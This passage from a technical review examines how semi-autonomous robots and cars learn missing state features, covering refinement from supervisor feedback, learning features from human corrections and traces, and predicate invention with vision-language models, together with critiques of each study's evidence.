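| Conscientious | With a vehicle behind: overtaking, waiting at an intersection, or doing anything at an intersection where there is another vehicle | With a vehicle behind: stopping, or edging forward after being stuck |
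| Rushed | – | Being stuck, stopping, or failing to go when the car has priority |

In the navigation test, the car had a new random route in each episode and six inactive features it could add. With both people, refinement brought it to 100% level-optimality on the states it visited in each episode, with far fewer feedback signals than the car without refinement. It added only features that the person used. Under the rules in the table, these could only be the weather and the time of day for Cautious, and the vehicle behind for Conscientious. The car left out the features for vehicles to the left and right, which neither person cared about. These were probably easier to reject than the campus decoys, since Basich and colleagues don't mention making them correlate with the relevant features.

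In the obstacle test, the car cannot ask for approval because decisions come too quickly. It can hand over control, drive under supervision or drive alone, but it starts without permission to drive alone. With refinement, it reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality on visited states with all three people, after fewer than 50 feedback signals.

The figure of 50 signals covers only the states the car visited in a given episode. Learning with nothing missing took slightly more than 100 signals in the same simulation, but that figure covers every state the car could reach, so the lower number does not show that refinement was faster. Refinement also raised the score across the whole state space with all three people, so the car had learned something about situations it had not yet been in.

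### Why the unrefined car handed over control

Without refinement, the car came to hand over control in much of the obstacle test. In the door example, which had similar costs, handing over was worthwhile only if the person would intervene more than nine times in ten. The car handed over at a much lower rate of intervention, probably because of how the simulation counts costs.

When the car hands over, the person completes the whole maneuver, for a single cost of 10. Supervised driving costs 1 at every step, plus 10 if the person overrides. Suppose that passing the obstacle takes four steps, that the car expects an override 30% of the time at each step, and that an override ends its part in the maneuver. Leaving aside the cost of the actions themselves, each step then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the car reaches each later step with a probability of 0.7 times that of the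 step before. The expected cost of supervision is

4 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) ≈ 10.1.

Handing over is already slightly cheaper, even though the person would leave the car alone at 70% of the steps.

The 30% is an average, like the 50% for closed doors. The weather, the light and the presence of a vehicle behind stay fixed throughout an episode. With Cautious, the car therefore faces an override at every step on a snowy day and could do most of the maneuver undisturbed on a sunny one, but it hands over control on both.

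Once the car hands control to the person, it also stops learning, because the person has nothing to approve or override. Basich and colleagues observed that these cars received no further feedback. A low number of feedback signals can therefore mean that the car predicts the person well, as the refined car does, or that it no longer attempts to drive itself, as with the unrefined car.

### How much the tests establish

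Refinement beat the fixed model in every simulation, across three versions of the algorithm, two kinds of task and several simulated people. This is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But the experiments satisfied those assumptions by design, and they made the problem easier in several ways than it would be outside a simulation.

Programmed rules generated all the feedback in the simulations, so the simulated people never got tired, changed their minds or reacted to how well the robot had been doing lately. The rules were especially simple in the driving tests. Basich and colleagues note that, given perfect knowledge of the person's feedback, the best level there is always either full human control or unsupervised driving. The car therefore only had to learn which of the two was right, and never faced a situation where it should ask first or drive under supervision.

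The lists of candidate features were also short, with five in the 2020 campus test, six in 2021, six in the navigation test and four in the obstacle test. In 2021, four of the six were useful, so a robot that picked four at random would have chosen exactly the right ones one time in 15. The results as a whole are unlikely to be due to luck, but searching several hundred features would be a much harder test.

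Every list also contained either the features the person used or, for pedestrian traffic, a good stand-in. Basich and colleagues never tested a robot whose list contained nothing useful. Such a robot should add no features, but the experiments don't show how often it would add an irrelevant one.

The most important gap in the tests is that Basich and colleagues compared refinement only with a system that could not add features. That system lacked information it needed, so almost any reasonable way of supplying the information would have beaten it. They did not compare refinement with an older method for splitting states, such as McCallum's U-Tree, or with simply asking the person.

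They also did not test the simplest alternative, which is to give the planner every feature from the start. They object that this creates too many states, but in the obstacle test the planner has only five positions for the car, five possibilities for the oncoming vehicle and a yes-or-no entry for priority, which makes 50 combinations. The four inactive features would multiply this by 24, to 1,200. Even after counting the levels of autonomy, that is a small planning problem. Refinement might still have let the car learn from fewer signals, since irrelevant features spread the same records over more states. A comparison with a car that used all the features would have shown whether it did.

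Basich and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits in 2020. They called their results preliminary, noted that the simulation had only a few highly abstract features, and said they were testing the method on a real robot that would work directly from its sensor data. They suggested that a neural network might find the missing distinctions there. The TurtleBot3 trial they published in 2021 instead used a ready-made feature for door type.

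### Work since 2022

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of refinement by an independent group, no trial with ordinary users and no report of a deployed robot that uses it. In 2022, Basich and colleagues mentioned preliminary tests on a prototype autonomous car. Those tests suggested that the car's model lacked features people cared about, which was a reason to develop refinement, but they did not test refinement itself.

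The method has a US patent, on online state space refinement, dated July 1, 2025. It appears in Patent Leaderboard's *Connor Basich*, a listing of his patents that links him to Nissan North America and the University of Massachusetts. This suggests commercial interest, but doesn't show that anyone has put the method into a car. The University of Texas at Austin's project page for *Introspective Autonomy*, the wider research program behind this work, lists wheeled robots on two campuses and a Nissan autonomous vehicle as test platforms, but doesn't connect any of them with refinement.

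The original group has since extended other parts of the system. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends it to several operators, as mentioned earlier. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) covers feedback that people give in advance, based on what they expect the robot to do next. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, presents refinement and these two extensions as separate ways of relaxing the original model's assumptions. Feedback given in advance could complicate the search for a missing feature, because the robot would first have to work out which future state and action the person had in mind.

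Other research has pursued similar goals by different methods. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes how to compute a machine's confidence from assessments of its own knowledge and abilities. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) is more closely related to this work. HCPS stands for human cyber-physical systems, in which people and machines work together. The method learns a simplified model of a human operator from recorded behavior, uses it to build a controller that adjusts the level of automation, and tests the controller against a more detailed simulation of the operator. If the controller fails to meet its objectives, the method uses recordings of the failures to learn a better model of the operator.

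Like refinement, this loop treats a failure as a sign that the model of the person is too coarse. Refinement starts from unpredictable feedback and chooses a feature from a list, whereas the loop starts from a failed test and relearns the operator's behavior. The researchers had not yet applied the loop in their case study, so it offers no independent evidence about how well this kind of repair works.

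## Asking a person for the missing feature

Refinement can only choose among features the robot already records. Suppose a supervisor keeps stopping the delivery robot because it carries hot drinks past open laptops, but no designer defined a feature for laptops. The search cannot find that feature, however many refusals the robot stores, but the supervisor could name it in one sentence.

A person can also identify the right feature when it is on the list but the robot can't pick it out from its records, as in the simulated campus building where door color matched door size perfectly. A short answer from a supervisor could have kept the TurtleBot3 from trying a second pull door.

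Most research on asking a person for a missing feature comes from a different setting, in which robot arms carry cups across cluttered tables. Andreea Bobu and colleagues did much of it, first at Berkeley and later at MIT. Their robots don't learn quite the same thing as a competence-aware system, which limits how far the results apply here.

### What the person wants and what the person permits

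The robot arms learn a reward function, which scores each way of doing a task by how well it matches the person's wishes. It is usually a weighted sum of features,

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ measures something about the robot's path, such as its distance from a laptop, and each weight θ is how much the person cares about it. If a feature is missing, no choice of weights gives the right scores.

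Refinement instead improves predictions of what the person will permit, which can differ from what they want. The supervisor in the door example wants the pull doors open, and refuses only because the robot can't open them. A robot that took the refusals to show what the supervisor wants might conclude that pull doors should stay shut, when the right response could be to call for help.

The same missing feature can matter for both purposes, so a good way of discovering features for one should help with the other. But the experiments below measured how well a robot learned someone's wishes or a task, not level-optimality.

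### Noticing that no known feature explains a correction

Before a robot can ask about a missing feature, it has to suspect that there is one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) introduced a way for a robot arm to do this when a person pushes it to correct it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm through the whole task.

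The method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. The probability of a human input u is proportional to

e^(−β C(u)),

where C(u) is the cost of the input and the path it leads to, under some weighting of the robot's features. The number β measures how well that weighting accounts for the person's behavior. At β = 0 every input is equally likely, and at a high β the person nearly always picks the cheapest one.

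Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so the robot had to treat every push as evidence for some weighting of the features it knew. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β along with the weights. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every weighting, the person's behavior looks close to random whatever the robot assumes they want, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

For demonstrations, the robot can check this by brute force, and in the experiments it tried 19 weightings with 9 values of β each. A push needs an answer while the arm is still moving, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, and then finds the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed them in the same way. Leaving out terms that don't depend on β, the log-probability of the actual push is

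(k/2) log β − βw(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²),

which is highest at

β̂ = k / [2w(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here k is the number of dimensions a push has, and w is the weight on the person's effort. (The paper writes w as λ, which already stands for the feedback profile here.)

Suppose the robot's only feature is its height above the table, pushes have two dimensions, and w = 1. Someone pushes the arm with a force of 3 downward and 0.5 sideways. A purely downward push of 3 would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference in squared force is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25 and β̂ is 4. If the person instead pushes 3 downward and 4 sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and β̂ is about 0.06. Most of that push did not affect the height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

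One push can reveal this much because it has a direction and a strength, which an approval or a refusal lacks. Refinement therefore needs several mixed answers before it can flag a state as possibly missing a feature.

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate with 12 people who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. With a fixed β, it drew false conclusions about the features it did have. Estimating β significantly reduced these errors and made no significant difference when the feature was present. The robot improved by learning less from pushes its features couldn't explain, so it still hadn't learned what the person wanted.

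The robot's confidence estimate can also fail to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate moving a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. When the demonstrations began from one starting position, the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one of them that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

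The robot made the opposite error with a feature it did have. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favored lowering it at once and keeping it low. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot identified the feature clearly only after pooling all 12. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

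### Teaching a feature by guiding the arm

Low confidence can prompt a robot to ask a person for the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the robot first asks the person to teach it only the missing feature, then tries to work out how much the person cares about that feature.

In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot represents its height above the table and the angle of the cup, but neither explains the push. It asks for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. The person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and from other heights.

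If the person rated positions by number instead, the robot would need a very large number of ratings, and people are unreliable at giving them precisely, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work. A trace requires only that the feature keeps getting weaker along the way.

A small neural network, φ, then learns to give each position s a value between 0 and 1. The probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′ is

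P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / [e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)],

and training minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s > s′) P(s′ > s)].

The first sum covers every pair of positions within a trace, where s came before s′. If the network gives the earlier position a 1 and the later one a 0, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the values are reversed, it adds 1.31. The second sum covers pairs that should have equal values, which are the starts of different traces and the ends of different traces. Each pair adds least when its two values match, which puts all the traces on a common scale.

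A few traces give the network a lot of training data because each contains many pairs of positions. In the experiments the average trace had 39 positions, which makes 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 ties among the starts and among the ends, for a total of 7,500 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward function and uses the push it couldn't explain to set the feature's weight.

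Using traces from an expert on a physical arm, FERL learned rewards closer to the truth than a neural network trained on full demonstrations did. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people teach three features each in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, but all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In a later test where people taught every feature from scratch, the robot still usually did better than the comparison method, but the results were less clear for features that novices had taught in simulation.

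Traces work well for distances and angles. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate abstract features such as comfort, and may find it cumbersome to teach features that change abruptly. The second problem is a serious obstacle for competence-aware systems, because many of the features in their tests are categories. A door either is a pull door or is not, so a person cannot teach that feature by guiding a robot from where it is strong to where it is weak.

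The robot also still needs a designer to make some decisions. The network learned poorly when it received both the positions and the orientations of the arm, because some of these numbers happened to vary together. The researchers therefore had to choose which kind of input to use for each feature.

### Features that are present but poorly taught

A robot that has the right feature but hasn't learned how to use it needs more feedback rather than another feature. If the campus robot that repeated a single delivery had started with visibility in its planner, it would still have learned nothing about blind corners, because it never came to one.

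Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this problem in learning from demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may let its distance from a laptop vary. The robot can't tell whether this person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues express the ambiguity by giving each feature its own β, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

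exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

If the person paid no attention to feature 1, β₁ is zero, so every value of θ₁ fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help determine θ₁.

In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The system then measures how much each remaining feature varies from one demonstration to the next, and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not attend to the feature. The robot names the feature it is unsure about, asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind, and uses them mainly to learn about it.

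Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real Franka arm. Each person gave three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The reward score, on a scale where the full range is 1, changed as follows:

- After the robot named the feature, it rose by 0.021.
- After the robot showed its current behavior, it fell by 0.016.
- After a request with no guidance, it fell by 0.018.

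The difference was statistically significant but small, and it depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot gave no special weighting to the demonstrations from the first condition, the score in that condition also fell by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit therefore came from the robot knowing which feature the new demonstrations were about. Knowing the feature could also help a competence-aware system, since a refusal with a stated reason is more useful than one without.

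Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's behavior, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, so the study did not test whether ASQ can find poorly taught features with real people. Merker and colleagues tested that only in simulation.

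*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea by having the robot ask a person to choose between two paths that differ in the feature it is unsure about. The robot also tells the person what to focus on. In two simulated tasks and a user study, choosing the paths this way and explaining what to focus on both improved learning, and they helped most when the robot could ask only a few questions.

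Refinement alone cannot distinguish an irrelevant feature from one that never varied in the records, because it rejects both.

### Correcting the robot in words

Language handles categories much more easily than arm movements do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, which uses a language model to turn a spoken or written correction into changes to the robot's features. Suppose the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

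- **Add.** If the existing features don't cover the correction, the language model names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
- **Generalize.** It broadens a feature that is too narrow, so that "laptop" becomes "electronic devices" and the robot also avoids phones.
- **Mask.** It removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

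The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler methods in a simulated grid world. A score of 1 means that the robot took the best possible path, and 0 means the worst. The columns show which edits the situation called for:

| Method | Add | Generalize | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with every feature and masks some | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
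| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

All four methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might do better at writing the whole list in one step, so the advantage of separate edits could be smaller now. The weakness of only adding features is more relevant here, because refinement also only adds them. It can't remove a feature it accepted by mistake, such as door color, or merge two features into a broader one.

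In one study, 12 people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, watched a robot in simulation and typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features, both for task performance and for understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects. The difference between FLEX and the masking method was significant only for understanding. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended preferences there too.

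FLEX depends on the language model's common sense to fill in what a person leaves out. This works for widely shared concerns, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Those concerns are often the ones that matter in a competence-aware system, since two passengers in the same car may intervene for different reasons. FLEX also ignores information about how much a feature matters, so it learns nothing new from "stay even further away" if it already has a feature for distance.

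### Moving the objects while the robot's path stays the same

A push on the robot's arm can be ambiguous even when the person knows what they mean by it. Pushing the arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the reason for the push. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, therefore keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, its position must be what made the motion unacceptable.

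Their system, FERRET, learns from these edits much as FERL learns from traces. In one test, a laptop stood next to a cup, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models could learn this from arm movements, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When the edits moved the laptop and left the cup in place, one of the new models learned a feature close to the right one. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL didn't connect the feature with the laptop at all.

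In another test, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned to avoid the laptop with closed cups too. Two of the new models almost eliminated this mistake. However, the researchers had listed properties such as "open" and "fragile" by hand, so the robot didn't have to discover that they existed.

These tests had no participants, since Ngui and colleagues generated all the edits themselves. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

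Editing the scene gives the robot a controlled comparison, which it lacks when door color and door size always go together. But a supervisor can't turn a pull door into a push door or clear the snow from a road just for a demonstration. Ngui and colleagues collect edits in extended reality, where the person works with virtual objects and can, for instance, swap a full cup for an empty one. A virtual building could allow similar edits to doors, but someone would have to create it.

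### Asking what differs between two situations

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) is the closest match to the problem of the doors, though it is older than most of this work. It studies an agent that starts unaware of some of the variables and actions that matter and learns about them from an expert.

The expert mostly leaves the agent alone. If the agent has been doing badly for a while, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. The agent records this advice for the situation as it sees it. Later, the expert may recommend the opposite in a situation that looks the same to the agent. Both recommendations are correct, but they seem to contradict each other, and the agent takes this as a sign that it is missing a variable. It asks the expert which variable differed between the two situations, and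 the expert names one.

In the door example, the robot would point to one closed door where it should have gone ahead and another where it should have called for help, and ask a person how they differed. The person might answer that the doors were of different types. The robot could ask as soon as it had found a single contradiction, and it would not need a list of candidate features.

The agent can also discover variables through rewards that it can't explain, and new actions through the expert's advice. Innes and Lascarides proved that its average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually falls to within the level that the expert tolerates. Their guarantee requires several things:

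- The expert knows the whole problem, cooperates, and is never wrong.
- The agent and the expert communicate in a formal language fixed in advance, so the agent never has to interpret ordinary speech.
- The best policy always reaches an end state eventually, wherever it starts.
- Every variable matters, in the sense that there are two situations that differ only in that variable and have different best actions.

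The agent must also be able to observe a variable once it knows about it.

The agent asks what differed between two situations, rather than why the expert's advice differed. If the push door was blue and the pull door was red, the expert could truthfully answer "color", even if color had no bearing on the advice. The requirement that every variable matters rules out such irrelevant answers, so anything the expert names is worth knowing. With a real supervisor, the robot would do better to ask why the two responses differed.

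In simulation, the agent started out knowing only one of the six variables and one of the four actions in a coffee-fetching task, and it learned to solve the full problem, which has 256 combinations of state and action. It also learned a factory task with 774,144 combinations. A more tolerant expert left out things that made little difference. In the coffee task, it often never mentioned that the robot could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry improved the result only slightly.

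### How well people can answer, and what it costs them

A real supervisor makes mistakes. If someone gives the right signal 95% of the time, two responses to the same kind of door will disagree about 9.5% of the time by chance. A robot that asked after every contradiction would sometimes ask about a difference that doesn't exist, and the person might invent one to be helpful. Waiting for a stronger pattern, as refinement does, would prevent most of these questions.

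People also may not know why they responded as they did. Bobu and colleagues consider it fair to assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting. That is more plausible for a cup above a laptop than for the driver stuck behind the parked truck, who might honestly say that the car was too slow and never mention the vehicle waiting behind them.

The user studies can't show whether people can work out the reasons for their own reactions, because no participant had to. In the studies of FERL, ASQ, FLEX and misspecification, the researchers told participants what to care about or showed them the correct behavior. This made it possible to measure how well the robot learned.

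A correct answer may still not be enough, because a person can name something the robot cannot sense. If a supervisor explains that they stopped the robot because of black ice, the robot cannot use the explanation until it has some way to detect ice. The robot may also have no record of the new feature's past values. The agent in Innes and Lascarides' study had to discard its old counts, although it kept a summary of what it had learned from them and so learned faster than an agent that started from scratch. With refinement, by contrast, the robot can immediately sort its stored answers by the new feature.

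The effort of answering depends on the form of the answer. In the FLEX study, a correction was a typed sentence. In the ASQ study, a person gave three demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, and FERL needed ten traces per feature. Refinement searches stored feedback, so it requires no effort from the person beyond what they spent giving that feedback.

The costs from the driving simulation allow a rough comparison. Suppose that answering a question costs the person 10, the same as taking over at one door. Knowing the type of door lowers the average cost per door from 6 to 5, so the savings equal the cost of the question after ten doors. If the person had to give ten traces at 10 each, this would take 100 doors. But each override at a pull door costs 11, including the supervision, so asking early has a lower total cost if it spares the person even one override that refinement would have needed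 as evidence.

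## Having a vision-language model invent the missing feature

A robot could also query a vision-language model instead of asking a person. Given a photograph of a door that opened when the robot pushed it and another of a door that didn't, the model may identify a pull handle on only the second, even if no designer thought to list door types. The robot can then have the model check all its stored photographs for pull handles and sort its old records by the new feature. A single pretrained model could replace both the list of candidate features that refinement needs and the detector for each one.

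Researchers call this predicate invention. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about objects, such as "the plate is dirty". The planner describes a situation by the predicates that are true in it. The predicate invention work described here is meant to predict which skills will succeed in which situations, not what a person will permit.

### Two signs that a predicate is missing

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot that already has skills such as picking up, pouring and wiping, but doesn't know when they work or what they change. The robot can tell whether an attempt succeeded, but it starts without any predicates.

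The system learns rules that a standard planner can chain together. Each rule lists which predicates must be true or false before a skill is used (its preconditions) and which predicates the skill changes (its effects). To find the preconditions, the system groups successful attempts that had the same effects and keeps the predicate values that all the attempts in a group shared at the start.

To collect data, the system has GPT-5 propose sequences of skills for the robot to try. The system simulates each sequence with its current rules and favors those with the right mix of expected successes and failures, such as half and half, and those that include pairs of skills the robot has rarely tried in a row.

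The failures are essential, because the system invents a predicate only after comparing a failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same skill. If s is the situation before an attempt and s′ the situation after it, the system looks for two kinds of pair:

- The rules predict success in both s₁ and s₂, but only the attempt in s₁ succeeded. The predicates must be missing something about the starting situation.
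- The predicates changed in the same way from s₁ to s₁′ as from s₂ to s₂′, but only the first attempt succeeded. The predicates must be missing something about the result.

In the experiments, pairs of the first kind led to most of the new predicates. The second kind mattered for skills that end a task, such as spreading peanut butter on bread. Without a predicate for peanut butter on the bread, a successful attempt and a failed one both appear to change nothing. No later skill depended on the peanut butter being there, so pairs of the first kind would never have shown that this predicate was missing.

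### From two photographs to a new rule

Yang and colleagues illustrate the first kind of pair with a skill called Stack, from their experiments with a Franka robot arm. Stack places an object on a plate, and it works only if the plate is clean and empty.

Suppose the robot has only two predicates so far, one for whether its gripper is empty and one for what it is holding. It has tried ten times to stack a bowl on a plate. The five attempts on a clean, empty plate succeeded, but the three on a dirty plate and the two on an occupied plate failed. The robot was holding the bowl every time, so its rules predict ten successes.

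The system picks one success and one failure and sends GPT-5 the photographs from just before each attempt. The prompt includes the skill's name, the two outcomes, the existing predicates and any that the system has already rejected. GPT-5 has to return one new predicate and a description of its meaning. The predicate must concern something visible, which excludes ideas such as "graspable" or "within reach", and it can refer only to the skill's input objects. One of the predicates GPT-5 invented for the Franka arm was "plate is dirty", which it defined by visible food traces that look different from the plate.

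GPT-5 then checks the new predicate against the stored photographs, and the system relearns its rules and gives the predicate a score:

score = (successes the rules allow + failures the rules exclude) / all attempts.

The old rules would have scored 5/10. With "plate is dirty", they also exclude the three failures on the dirty plate, so the score is 8/10. The system accepts a predicate if the score is above a threshold of 0.5 on the real robots and 0.6 in simulation. The two failures on the occupied plate still contradict the rules, so the system sends GPT-5 another pair. If the answer is "nothing is on the plate", the score reaches 10/10. The rule that the Franka arm actually learned for Stack contains both conditions.

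An irrelevant predicate can pass this test, because the system builds its rules from the successful attempts and the rules therefore allow nearly all of them. If seven attempts in ten succeeded, such a predicate would score about 0.7, which is enough to pass. Yang and colleagues write that the system checks whether a predicate improves the model, but their pseudocode never compares the new score with the old one. Refinement does make this comparison.

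### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved every pair of this kind, its rules agree with every attempt it has recorded, but they do not prove that GPT-5 will invent a predicate that resolves a given pair.

A second theorem covers future attempts. It assumes that GPT-5 labels every photograph correctly and that there is a fixed, finite number |H| of possible models. After K rounds of data collection, the probability that the average error is still above ε is then at most

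|H| e^(−Kε).

The error therefore tends to zero as the robot collects more data, but the formula gives no useful estimate of how much data it needs, because the paper's upper limit on |H| grows extremely fast with the number of predicates and objects. With six predicates, five skills and five objects, the Franka arm would need more than 10⁷⁵ rounds for the formula to guarantee an average error below 10%. The experiments used three to five rounds, so the case for the method in practice rests on their results.

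### Results in a simulated kitchen and on two robots

The simulated robot had to assemble burgers by picking up, placing, stacking, cutting and cooking ingredients. Yang and colleagues gave it 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 impossible ones, which it solved by recognizing that no plan would work. The table shows the average share solved, over five runs for most methods:

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
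|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper, choosing among the proposed sequences at random | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| ViLa, in which a vision-language model plans directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5 invents predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper, trying skills at random | 4% | 0% | 100% |

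The second row is the best evidence that a model can find a feature the designers left out. The simulator's eight predicates together fully describe any state, but none of them directly expresses whether an object has something on top of it, so a planner that used them kept trying to pull ingredients out from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented a predicate for this and solved nearly twice as many hard problems.

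The method for deciding when to invent a predicate also matters. When GPT-5 looked at all the photographs and invented predicates in batches, it kept adding them after it had enough. The extra predicates put needless preconditions in the rules, and the robot solved almost none of the hard problems.

SkillWrapper sometimes had to try several plans before one worked, and on hard problems it tried 6.3 on average. Random exploration's perfect score on impossible problems is misleading, because that robot had learned so little that it rarely found a plan for any problem.

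On the Franka arm, SkillWrapper learned in three small setups and solved about three quarters of the test problems, compared with two thirds for an expert's rules and just under half for ViLa. It recognized only two thirds of the impossible problems. A second robot, with two Kuka arms, had to open a jar and spread peanut butter with a knife. Mistakes could be permanent, because the robot could not pick the knife up again after dropping it on the table. SkillWrapper overtook every competing method there within five rounds of learning. Both tests were small, with three runs each and five problems in each part of the Franka test.

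The whole set of experiments took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5 and cost $96.59, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Proposing many predicates and keeping a few

A robot can also invent predicates before it has failed at anything. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a few human demonstrations, with photographs from before and after each step. Its method, pix2pred, has a vision-language model list statements about the objects in each demonstration. Pix2pred then removes statements about objects that aren't there and generalizes the rest, so that "the apple is on the round coffee table" becomes a predicate for any movable object and any table.

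In most of the test domains this produced over 100 predicates, many of them nearly synonymous. The model then labels each one as true or false in every photograph. A search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves a score J, which measures how well the resulting rules support planning. A lower J is better, and the search stops when the improvement

J(before) − J(after)

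falls to a chosen threshold or below. If two predicates mean the same thing, this favors the one that the model labels more reliably.

In simulation, the method failed completely when it kept every predicate instead of selecting among them. It also did worse when the vision-language model chose the useful predicates itself, because the model picked overlapping ones such as "cooked" and "raw" for the same burger patty.

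Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They used six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table and ten of operating a juicer. The tests introduced new objects, surroundings and goals. Pix2pred produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning tests and 10 of the 15 juicing tests. ViLa, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 of the cleaning tests and 5 of the juicing tests. These figures don't measure whether Spot carried out the plans successfully.

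In simulation, pix2pred beat earlier approaches in four of five comparisons. Part of its advantage came from a predicate it had invented for an empty hand. In about half of the burger tests, the robot started out holding something, which never happened in the demonstrations. Using this predicate, pix2pred's planner had the robot put the object down first, while ViLa tried to pick up the next ingredient anyway.

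Pix2pred builds its vocabulary once, from demonstrations in which every step works, so it cannot react when two situations that look the same later turn out differently. Unlike refinement, it does not search for an unpredictable state. Athalye and colleagues suggest using Pix2pred to create an initial model that a method such as SkillWrapper could correct through experience.

### Learning about processes outside the robot's control

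Sometimes the missing feature concerns something that happens without the robot acting. In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which a jug fills under a running tap, water heats up or dominoes knock each other over. Their system learns predicates together with rules for these processes, including how long each one takes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes the predicates and writes a short Python program to test each one. A search then keeps a small set of predicates that are useful for explaining the recorded events and for planning. The system also uses a language model to suggest possible causes for each change, and compares how well they fit the data.

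Liang and colleagues wrote a prompt for learning from failed attempts, in which they ask for properties that would make the goal unreachable, such as an object being too heavy to move. In the experiments, however, they generated candidate predicates only once, from the initial successful demonstrations. Later failures could affect only which of these candidates the system used and what it learned about processes. The experiments therefore do not test whether a failure can lead to a useful new predicate.

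In five simulated domains, with 50 new tasks per run and five runs, the system solved nearly all the tasks in three domains and over 80% in the other two. It beat ViLa, as well as an earlier rule-learning method and a reinforcement learning method that had 1,000 times as many interactions. The rule-learning method did poorly even though it started with all the necessary predicates, because it could not represent delays properly. Part of the difficulty was therefore timing, which a new predicate alone would not have solved.

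The system still failed at times because it found only part of a condition. In the water-boiling task, it learned that water spills if there is no jug under the tap, but not that water also spills if the jug is already full. The tests didn't cover perception, because the Python programs read object features directly from the simulator instead of interpreting camera images. There was no trial on a physical robot.

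### Outcomes and feedback as evidence

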